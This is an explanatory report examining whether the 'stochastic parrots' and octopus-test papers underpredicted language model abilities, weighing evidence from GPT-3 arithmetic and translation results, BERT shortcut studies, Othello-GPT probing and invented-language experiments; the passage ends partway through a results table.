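# Did the stochastic parrots view underpredict language model capabilities?

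## What the 2020 and 2021 papers said language models could not do

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to express their view that such a system recombines pieces of language by probability, with no reference to what they mean. Critics, many of them worried about the risks of advanced AI, argue that the phrase led people to greatly underestimate what language models would do from GPT-4 (2023) onward, and that it still misleads people about what is coming. Bender and her allies answer that the phrase describes how the systems work, and that better output does not make the description less true.

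*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that language models handle the form of language but have no access to its meaning ("NLU" is natural language understanding). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published a year later, cites it for its central claim. In this report, "the parrot view" means the position the two papers share.

A language model learns by predicting text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower the sum of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. If the training text often continues "three plus five equals" with "eight", training raises the probability of "eight" there. To generate text, the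 model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Most of the early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 Google model that instead predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT had 340 million parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. A pure language model is trained only on this kind of prediction, without pictures, human ratings or program results.

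### The argument from form

Bender (2024) recalls in talk slides how the 2020 paper came about. After BERT appeared, researchers kept describing it and similar models as "understanding" language, which led to long arguments on Twitter and then to the paper.

Its definitions carry most of the weight. Form is whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language: a window that someone should open, a bank balance, an imaginary country. With E as the set of expressions in a language and I as the set of communicative intents, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

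M ⊆ E × I

which is to say a set of pairs (e, i), where speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand is to recover i from e. The same e can sit in many pairs. "It's cold in here" can report a temperature or ask someone to shut the window. So they add a relation C between expressions and standing meanings, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across contexts. A listener gets from the words to the standing meaning by knowing the language, and from there to the intent by guessing at the speaker's situation and state of mind.

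Bender and Koller argue that a pure language model sees an enormous number of expressions but never the intents behind them, so its data doesn't contain enough signal to learn which expressions go with which intents. More text would only add more expressions, and they say explicitly that neither the amount of text nor the type of model matters to their argument. They grant that a model can learn that "coconut" and "mango" are alike because the words appear in similar contexts. But this similarity doesn't connect either word to a fruit, and they call it a weak reflection of meaning.

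They also answer the objection that children learn language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief play with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. On this account, children need another person who is attending to the same thing they are.

The argument's weakest step is inferring that a learner has no way to learn about intents because it never observes one. People with intents wrote the text about a world that has its own structure, so the text varies with both their intents and that structure. How much a learner could reconstruct from that variation looks like an empirical question, and the definition of M does not settle it.

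Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than its reputation, because it applies only to systems trained on form alone. They allow that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from dialogues that record whether the speakers succeeded, or from datasets in which people have labelled how two sentences relate. They also allow that unit tests in computer code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, would give a model partial grounding, a connection between symbols and something beyond them, if its developer had equipped it to interpret the tests.

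### The octopus, the program and the photograph

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics. After listening long enough, he can predict how B will reply to A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

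At first A and O only make small talk, and O may well pass as B, because such conversation is mostly sociable and a reply has only to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he can notice that B used to praise similarly worded messages, so he sends praise. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads meaning into the reply. In the last stage, a bear is chasing A, who has a few sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon out of them. O fails here because a useful answer requires linking words to actual bears and sticks. It also requires reasoning and inventiveness, which the paper mentions in passing.

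The story resembles John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces faultless Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Searle accepts that the answers are faultless but denies that the man understands Chinese, whereas Bender and Koller expect O's replies to give him away sooner or later.

Bender and Koller also give two thought experiments that don't involve the octopus. In the first, engineers train a language model of any kind on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. They then ask it to execute a program and expect the correct result. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Testers show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs are jumping, or which part of the picture someone meant by "What a cute dog!" Bender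 and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" because the training doesn't provide what a system would need to pass them, and they say that this is the point. They also commit to a standard by writing that a system that has learned the meaning of a programming language knows how to execute code in it.

In "Climbing towards NLU", Bender and Koller also reported two small experiments they ran in December 2019 on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the first, GPT-2 had to continue a scene in which a man with some sticks flees a bear. One continuation suggested that he strap the sticks to his chest and run, and another that he punch the bear and go to the store. Bender and Koller judged all five continuations useless to the person being chased. In the second, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once began a story without giving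 a number.

### What the parrot paper added

Bender and colleagues had GPT-3 in mind when they wrote, but most of their paper is about the energy and money that large models require, the undocumented web text they are trained on, the prejudices they absorb, and how extremists or fraudsters might use them. About two of the ten pages of text discuss understanding. Bender told the University of Washington's news service that the question was what dangers the approach might pose.

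The fifth section concerns misdirected research. Language models were setting records on tests of language understanding, and many researchers had turned to measuring how well BERT and related models did. Bender and colleagues write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in this work. They cite experiments in which the models' scores dropped when researchers removed accidental cues from a test, and they repeat the 2020 argument that training data consisting only of form give no access to meaning.

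"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also discusses why people take a language model's output for meaningful text. It argues that human readers automatically interpret language by building a picture of whoever produced it, including that person's beliefs and intentions, even when nobody is there. The coherence of machine text is therefore, in the paper's words, "in the eye of the beholder". The paper says that no intention to communicate lies behind this text, and that it draws on no model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot."

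### The evidence from BERT

The experimental evidence was the only evidence in the papers that did not depend on the definition of meaning. All of it concerns models that researchers had first trained to predict text and then fine-tuned, which means they trained them further on labelled examples of one task.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Suspicious of this result, Niven and Kao trained BERT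 on the assumptions alone, which gave it no argument to judge, and it still reached 71%. Much of this was due to the word "not". It appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of items, and in those items the assumption containing it was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the right answer reversed, so that "not" was equally common in right and wrong answers. BERT's average fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and its best run fell to 53%.

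The second study found starker results than the first but drew milder conclusions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails anything built from its own words. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not. BERT scored 84% on the standard test. The researchers then generated 30,000 sentence pairs to test three such shortcuts. BERT was right 95 to 99% of the time when a shortcut gave the right answer, but only 4 to 16% of the time when it gave the wrong one, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On simple swaps of subject and object, BERT got none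 right.

McCoy and colleagues put most of the blame for BERT's failure on its training examples, rather than concluding that it was incapable of the task. In those examples, 2,158 cases supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradicted it. When they added examples of the missing kinds, BERT scored nearly 100% on new sentences of those kinds. Its scores on kinds they had held back ranged from near-perfect to zero, so part of the improvement probably came from memorising sentence patterns.

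Bender and Koller cite both of these studies. The 2021 paper also cites Niven and Kao, but replaces the second study with *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* by Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), who built a program to find accidental cues automatically. The program repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random portions of a dataset and removes the examples whose labels they predict most reliably. Filtering a popular inference dataset this way cut the best model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

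That is a large drop, but it hardly shows a lack of understanding. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, and the filter had deliberately removed items that were easy to predict from a model's features. Le Bras and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the misleading pairs from the shortcut study. RoBERTa got 88% of the word-overlap cases right, compared with BERT's 16%, but scored below 30% on the other two shortcuts. The comparison is rough because the two models had trained on different inference datasets, but it suggests that some of BERT's failures were specific to BERT.

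Bender and Koller exempt fine-tuned systems from their argument because, they say, labelled examples contain more than form. Yet every model in these experiments was fine-tuned, and neither paper addresses this problem. The experiments show that BERT took shortcuts on particular datasets, and they were a fair warning against inferring understanding from leaderboard scores. They could not show that language models in general would keep taking shortcuts, so that part of the parrot view rested on the argument from form.

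### Three kinds of claim

The two papers mix claims about meaning, claims about model behaviour and advice to researchers. Much of the later disagreement comes from mistaking one for another.

The claim most purely about meaning is in the abstract of the 2020 paper: "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" means in advance of any experiment. If meaning is a relation to intents and the training contains no intents, then nothing the system writes can count against the claim. Even coherent output can't, because the 2021 paper attributes any sense in the output to the reader. The phrase "without any reference to meaning" makes the same kind of claim. Output also can't settle the claim that language models have no model of the world, but researchers can look inside a network for one.

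Bender and Koller (2020) also ask whether the field is pursuing the right goal, and they recommend harder tests, evaluation across many tasks and suspicion of good results. Bender and colleagues (2021) want researchers to work on smaller, carefully documented datasets and on finding out how models achieve their scores. One can follow this advice without accepting the theory of meaning behind it, but the advice does rely on a tentative forecast. Bender and colleagues think it "far from clear" that beating such tests with large models brings general language understanding any closer.

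Most of the claims about behaviour, which a test can refute, are in the 2020 paper. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its utterances to the world. This prediction is hard to pin down, since a defender can always say that a test a model has passed was not sensitive enough, but the examples of the bear, the Java program and the photographs make it more specific. The claim most open to refutation is in the second appendix, which calls the three-plus-five problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". The natural reading is that no pure language model will do the sum, because "we would argue" refers to an argument that sets no limit on time or data. Reading the sentence as a remark about 2019 is possible, but requires stretching "current" to cover all of it.

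One passage in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) turns a behavioural claim into a claim about meaning. It discusses translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. According to the paper, if these came to match ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict its conclusion. The next sentence gives a different interpretation, that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding.

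The 2021 paper makes that move more generally, stating in its introduction that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This names no task that models cannot do, and after any success one can say that the task was approachable through form after all. Bender and colleagues also did not expect scores to stall. They wrote that models had already "bulldozed" some tests, and they expected models to keep growing for as long as size improved performance. Their sentence about success rules something out only when read together with the 2020 paper's examples, where Bender and Koller said which tasks they thought could not be approached through form.

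## The papers' own test cases, run on later models

### Three plus five

The sum is the easiest of these examples to check. Bender and Koller tried it on GPT-2 in December 2019. In May 2020, OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which included ten arithmetic tests. By the time Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference on 7 July, OpenAI's results had already contradicted their statement that no pure language model could solve the problem.

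GPT-3 fits the definition of a pure language model because OpenAI trained it to predict text and the arithmetic tests changed none of its parameters. For each test, the researchers drew 2,000 random problems, wrote them as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" and accepted only exact answers. Some prompts contained only the question, while others put one or more solved problems before it. GPT-3's scores on addition were as follows.

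| Size of the numbers | No solved examples | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 digits | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Up to 3 digits | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Up to 4 digits | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Up to 5 digits | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

The 80.2% comes from the body text of OpenAI's paper, while the results table reprinted in *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) has 80.4%. The problems in the top row used numbers from 0 to 99, so three plus five is one of 10,000 possible problems.

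GPT-3 could very likely have memorised the answer to three plus five, since there are only a hundred single-digit sums and the web is full of them. The prediction was still wrong, because it said a pure language model would not manage the problem, by memory or otherwise. Memorisation is also a poor explanation of the three-digit scores, since there are a million possible additions of numbers from 0 to 999. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 sums it had tested, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The search would have missed sums laid out in other ways, such as in columns. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which the researchers took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. A model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake, but it would still be using a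 procedure that works on sums that were not in its training text.

Larger models did much better at arithmetic, though Bender and Koller's argument implies that size should have made no difference. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, and the GPT-2 they tested was far smaller.

GPT-2's trouble with arithmetic also seems not to have been built in. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a GPT-2 that researchers trained further on sums with the numbers split into digits. It reached high accuracy even on four- and five-digit problems, where GPT-3 did badly, but it did not learn to multiply reliably. A defender of the stochastic parrots view could class solved sums as labelled examples, and so as more than form, but a line reading "three plus five equals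 eight" is also ordinary text.

Five samples from one prompt were weak evidence in any case. The essay *GPT-3*, a record of experiments that began in June 2020, argues that sampling can show that a model knows something but can't show that it doesn't, because a different prompt might have worked. Its best example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. Better prompts later raised the score to over 70%.

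The parrot view does get some support from the way these models did arithmetic. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments, reports that accuracy closely followed how often the numbers appeared in training text, and that small changes of wording could throw models off in word problems even when the solution stayed the same. Someone who had grasped addition would not depend so heavily on which numbers came up. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) likewise found GPT-3 perfect on additions and subtractions up to 1,000 but able to solve only "very specific instances" beyond that. (This was a brief case study, which may be why its first figure is better than OpenAI's own.)

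By 2025 much smaller models than GPT-3 had closed most of this gap. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models, which are models that haven't been tuned to follow instructions. None had special training in arithmetic. On simple additions, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 scored 100%, OLMo 2 scored 99% and Google's Gemma 2 scored 98.5%. Three of the four had between seven and nine billion parameters.

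OpenAI's paper also tested GPT-3 on reversed words. Given "stcejbo", it was meant to return "objects", but it succeeded on fewer than 1% of words. Reversing letters is manipulation of form, whereas Bender and Koller had picked arithmetic as a task that requires connecting language to a world outside it. Their distinction between form and meaning implies that GPT-3 should have found reversing words easier than the sums, but it did worse. The likely reason is that a typical token covers most of a word, so the model doesn't receive the letters one at a time.

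### The bear and the catapult

GPT-2's advice to punch the bear and go to the store is hard to defend, but Bender and Koller don't say what a good answer would be. The usual safety advice in North America is to fight back if a black bear attacks but to play dead if a brown bear does, so the right use of the sticks depends on the species, which the prompt doesn't specify.

GPT-3 did moderately well on similar practical questions. OpenAI tested it on PhysicalQA, a set of questions about how everyday objects behave, meant to probe grounded understanding. GPT-3 chose the right one of two answers 81% of the time without examples and 82.8% with them. The previous record, from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for the task, was 79.4%, and people scored over ten points higher than GPT-3. OpenAI warned that some of the test might have leaked into the training text.

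The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a case against GPT-2 much like Bender and Koller's, publishing examples in which it lost track of simple events. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, reports that GPT-3 handled all of the examples its author had retried. Other testers got worse results. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes someone asking GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. At various times it answered that it was safe, that it was not, and that it depended on whether the person had a TV. On 18 March 2022 it gave the same sensible warning twice. The title suggests that OpenAI was correcting answers by hand. Another possibility is that the warnings came from a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, which OpenAI was also offering by then. Either way, the better answers may not have come from a pure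 language model.

The 2020 paper says that a neural network's internal representations are not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, an essay attacking the parrot view, Gyges replies that some models trained only on text can explain how to build one, and that the octopus's lack of hands is beside the point. The essay's other example is from March 2023, when researchers asked an early GPT-4, apparently trained on text alone, to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, resting the laptop on them, and then adding the bottle and the nail. This is a single hand-picked answer, but it is good, and it is hard to see how a model could produce it by imitating replies to similar messages, as the octopus did.

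None of this exactly reproduces the octopus story. The octopus had only two people's telegrams to learn from, while GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of web text, which surely included advice about bears. A person who had heard nothing but those telegrams might also be stuck for an answer. Gyges grants that a real octopus would fail, for lack of brains and data, but thinks that a far cleverer creature would on the whole come to understand the language if it lived for a million years and took in every text message and phone call ever made. This is the main disagreement, because Bender and Koller hold that more text only adds more expressions. Gyges has the stronger case about behaviour, at least, since text turned out to contain enough for a model to give useful practical advice, even if GPT-3 gave it unreliably.

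### The Java program and the photographs

Later models provide much less evidence about the Java thought experiment, because no developer has had a reason to train a model under its conditions. Code on GitHub is full of comments and unit tests that record what programs do, and someone would first have to remove them. Instead, as Gyges points out, developers now train models on the results of running code.

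Without any extra training, GPT-3 wrote code for simple web pages from descriptions such as a row of buttons in random colours, and according to *GPT-3* the result often worked or needed only small repairs. But Bender and Koller had asked for a program's output, which is a different skill. In the closest of OpenAI's tests, the model had to evaluate short expressions such as 6+(4*8), which take two steps. GPT-3 got 21.3% of these right with solved examples and 9.75% without. If executing code is the standard for understanding it, the GPT-3 of 2020 mostly failed.

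The strict prediction about Java may well be true, but it isn't very informative, because a human student who never saw what any program did would also have trouble.

Much the same is true of the photographs. Models from GPT-4 onward can answer questions about pictures, but their developers trained them on pictures paired with text, which the 2020 paper had said might work. For the unpaired version, Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, in which networks trained separately on text and on images came to represent things in similar ways, and more so as they grew. If the representations are similar enough, one could in principle match them without captions. That makes the test less "ridiculous" than Bender and Koller thought, though the finding falls far short of showing that such a model could count the jumping dogs.

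### Translation

Bender and Koller had named one result that would seem to contradict their conclusion, which was a model matching ordinary translation systems without learning from translated pairs. GPT-3 came close within months. OpenAI had not trained it to translate, and 93% of the words in its training text were English. Researchers score translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. With several examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French into English, against 35.0 for the best ordinary system OpenAI's researchers had found. It scored 40.6 against 40.2 from German, and 39.5 against 39.9 from Romanian.

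GPT-3 did much worse than rival systems when translating from English, scoring 32.6 against 45.6 into French and 21.0 against 38.5 into Romanian. OpenAI's researchers also doubted that they had found the strongest rivals for French and German into English, and their prompts included up to 64 example translations. Without any examples, GPT-3 scored only 21.2 from French into English. The prompt may partly explain that low score, as later researchers found that a bare prompt labelling the two languages worked better than ten examples in OpenAI's format.

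A more serious problem is that nobody had checked whether such models learned without translated pairs. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used software to find passages that switched between English and one of 44 other languages, then looked within each passage for sentences that were translations of each other. Only 0.34% of the passages contained a translated pair, but in a training set of 780 billion tokens this came to more than 30 million pairs. The pairs were good enough that an ordinary French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number from a standard collection.

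Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the pairs to find out how much they mattered. Removing the passages that contained translations, about 0.5% of the data, lowered a one-billion-parameter model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. The same removal lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model still scored 17.3 when they removed nearly all non-English text, although only on languages in the Latin alphabet and perhaps because of foreign text that the filter had missed.

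So GPT-3 and PaLM did not cleanly meet the condition in the 2020 paper. PaLM's training data had millions of translated pairs, and GPT-3's web text must have had some too. But the pairs explain less as models grow, since the larger model lost so little without them. They are also an awkward defense of the parrot view, because a French sentence next to its English translation is still only text, with no communicative intent attached.

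### Which systems count as language models

Results from 2026 go far beyond three plus five. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning". Strictly speaking, this result cannot refute Bender and Koller's claims about pure language models, because OpenAI's recent models are not pure language models.

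The main reply to the whole list of failed predictions is that later models learned from more than form, and both papers support it. The 2021 paper defines a language model as a system trained on string prediction, and the 2020 paper had already exempted training data that goes beyond form. Today's leading models have learned from images and sometimes from sound. They have also learned from people's ratings of their answers and from automatic checks of their code and mathematics. Many can also call tools, so a correct sum might come from a calculator. If all this counts as grounding, the success of these models doesn't contradict Bender and Koller's argument and might even support it. Gyges concedes that one could take it as confirming that meaning requires grounding.

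The reply does not support the arithmetic claim, because GPT-3 was a pure language model and could add. The four base models from 2025 had no instruction tuning either.

It also means that anyone who exempts today's models from the test can't then call them parrots. Gyges presents this as a dilemma. If the argument covers only systems trained on string prediction, it no longer describes any frontier model, and using it against current AI is "like proving that telegraphs cannot carry video, so TVs are impossible." Anyone who says it does cover current systems has gone beyond its premises. Gyges overreaches in claiming that modern models have access to meaning on Bender and Koller's own terms. Bender and Koller said only that a model could conceivably learn meaning from such data, but the dilemma doesn't depend on Gyges's claim.

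People do call these systems parrots, and Bender's presentation encourages it. Her talk slides introduce "generative AI" as systems that answer the question "What word comes next?", extend the term to machines that make images and video, and then go through the 2020 argument. She may be right that the term covers too much, but a listener is unlikely to realize that the argument exempts most of the products the term covers. *New York* magazine's profile of her, *You Are Not a Parrot*, likewise describes the octopus paper as showing what the technology behind ChatGPT "can and cannot do".

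A defender can also take the second option and argue that the newer kinds of training and tools don't change anything essential. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) comes close to this in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the parrot passage. He considers a model that looks up live data to confirm that a train has left, and finds this useful but not a change "at the level of meaning", because the train's position reaches the model as more text. He is less sure about human ratings, since they tie the model to people outside it. He finds it hardest to accept the passage's claim that the output has no basis in any model of the reader's state of mind, because an entire industry adjusts its systems to suit an imagined reader. His position is consistent, but it gives up the exemption for the newer systems, because if they are still parrots, what they can do is evidence about what parrots can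 do.

Salvaggio has nevertheless stopped using the metaphor for agentic systems, where models carry out tasks over many steps, often with several copies directing one another. He had called these "stochastic flocks". In *On Flocks*, a post on his site Cybernetic Forests, he says he doesn't disagree with the parrot paper. But after defending it to a room of AI designers in San Francisco, he concluded that many people stop listening once they hear the phrase. He also mentions an article by Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", and says he was no longer confident that Bender wanted his help.

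Bender suggested that the hostility to the metaphor had something to do with misogyny, and Salvaggio agreed. A week later she objected to the opening of his essay on flocks, "AI technology is advancing", and asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring the advance. He had written of taking these systems seriously without denying what they do, which she read as implying that she and her coauthors denied something. When she asked what he thought the systems could do, Salvaggio answered that they generate text, code or images, and that sometimes this is what people asked for.

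## Whether better output is still form without meaning

### What readers supply

When a language model does something the parrot view seemed to rule out, Bender replies that the apparent meaning comes partly from the reader. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) said that when a model's output seems to make sense, "it's because we are making sense of it".

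The reply rests on a theory of communication. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026) illustrates it with a short exchange. A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks A should take the umbrella, and B answers, "I didn't say that." The word "yes" did not contain the advice, which A inferred by guessing what B had in mind. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article, argues that people understand all language this way, by reflex, even when a machine produced the words.

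Bender's main historical example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum thought anyone who saw the rules would realise that it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender grants that today's chatbots are more complex, but writes that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form".

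ELIZA does show that a conversation can feel meaningful when only one side means anything. It is less help in explaining correct answers, because a generous reader who finds wisdom in a vague reply still can't make a wrong sum right. When software runs a program or checks a proof that a model wrote, no reader is there to fill in what is missing.

The reply that better output is still form without meaning works as a claim about meaning, but Bender has sometimes extended it to accuracy, where it fails. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a November 2024 lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking a model a question to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a random stock answer. GPT-3's scores on addition were far too high to be luck. She may have meant that training rewards likely text,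 whether or not it is true. That is a good reason to check a model's answers, but it doesn't make them random.

### The library in Thailand

Bender also updates the octopus story in her 2023 slides. She asks her audience to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food but no people to talk to. Every document that contains pictures or any language other than Thai has been removed. She then asks whether they could learn Thai, and how.

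She considers the strategies people might try. An illustrated encyclopedia would help, but it has been removed. You could look for recurring strings of letters and work out that they are grammatical particles, which tells you something about form. You could also look for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. She concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

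The learner here has a national library and unlimited time, while the octopus had only two people's telegrams. The learner is also human, so a lack of intelligence can't explain the failure.

Most people would probably fail, as Bender expects. But the story relies on our sense of what a person could work out by looking, which is a poor guide to what training can produce when it adjusts billions of numbers to predict an enormous amount of text. It also takes very little outside information to get started. Someone who can count could learn the Thai digits from the page numbers, use them to read a table of sums, and then find the words for "plus" and "equals". Bender would rightly say that knowing how to count is outside information, which a pure language model starts without. Researchers can investigate whether training on text alone can produce something equivalent by examining the inside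 of the network.

### Looking for a model of the world

The 2021 paper says that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, and Bender repeated the claim in Toronto in 2023. Researchers test such claims in two ways.

The first is probing. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact off these numbers. The simplest kind is linear. Given activations h, it computes

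softmax(Wh + b)

which is a probability for each possible answer, and W and b are all it has to learn. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the fact in some form. But the network might not be using it. The second method, intervention, checks for that. Researchers change the activations so that they encode a different fact, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the output changes to match.

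Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a small network trained on move records from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only to predict the next move in lists such as "E3, D3, C4". It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to. Its training data did not include the rules or a description of the board. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which reused the network, its training games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to learn.

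The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* reports that 93.29% of the Othello network's predicted moves were illegal before training, and only 0.01% after. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, which keep changing in ways that the list of moves doesn't show directly.

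A linear probe for the colour of each square was wrong 20.4% of the time, but more complex probes recovered the board well. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to encode a different board, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. According to a summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors, judged against the edited board, before the edit and 0.12 after it. The method worked even on boards unlike those in the training games.

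The probes alone would not have settled much. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. He and his colleagues used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and the probes were about 99% accurate. A linear probe can do so little computation that the activations must already have represented the board in a simple form. The first linear probe had failed because it classified discs by color, which was the wrong description of the board.

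Othello-GPT is strong evidence against a general rule that training on strings can't produce a model of what lies behind them. The network received only form, yet it built and used a representation of the board, which its data never displayed. The experiment also bears on an objection in Bender's 2026 article, that claims about what models can do extrapolate from test scores without a theory of how the system produces correct answers. It supplies part of that theory for one small case, producing legal moves in Othello.

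English is still very different from Othello. The moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas a newspaper leaves out most of the state of the world and gets some of it wrong. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also has no connection to physical discs, so someone who thinks meaning requires such a connection can accept every result without changing their view.

Models of messier domains can be much worse. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes work by Keyon Vafa on a model that gives directions in Manhattan. A model with a proper map should use the same map throughout a trip, but Vafa says this one was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn." He thinks such systems memorise countless rules that usually look like understanding but occasionally turn out not to fit together. So legal moves or sensible directions don't establish that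 a model has a coherent picture of its domain. But Vafa's model isn't evidence that text prediction never produces one, since Othello-GPT learned in a similar way and did much better. The quality of a model's picture of the world seems to depend on the domain and the training, so the 2021 paper's flat denial was too strong.

A defender could read the denial more narrowly. On Bender's slide, it follows a line about how people in conversation build a shared model of the world. If she means that a language model takes no part in this, a board encoded in its activations does not contradict the denial. But the phrase was "any model of the world", and most readers would take it to rule out Othello-GPT's board too.

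### Invented languages

Probing requires access to a network's activations and a guess about what to look for. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used only model output. They tested what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that a model's behaviour can be reduced to token co-occurrence, surface patterns of syntax and similar regularities. They say people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply this, whether or not its authors intended it.

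They designed the test so that familiar patterns would lead to the wrong answer. They described invented rules of language in English and gave no examples of correct output. For each rule, they collected 50 responses from each of five setups: GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step "thinking".

The clearest test used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the first condition, the model wrote an ordinary story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs, but the model was still told to write an ordinary story. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the model was told to write a story in it. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third conditions should give similar results. The figures below are the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the rare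 list.

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

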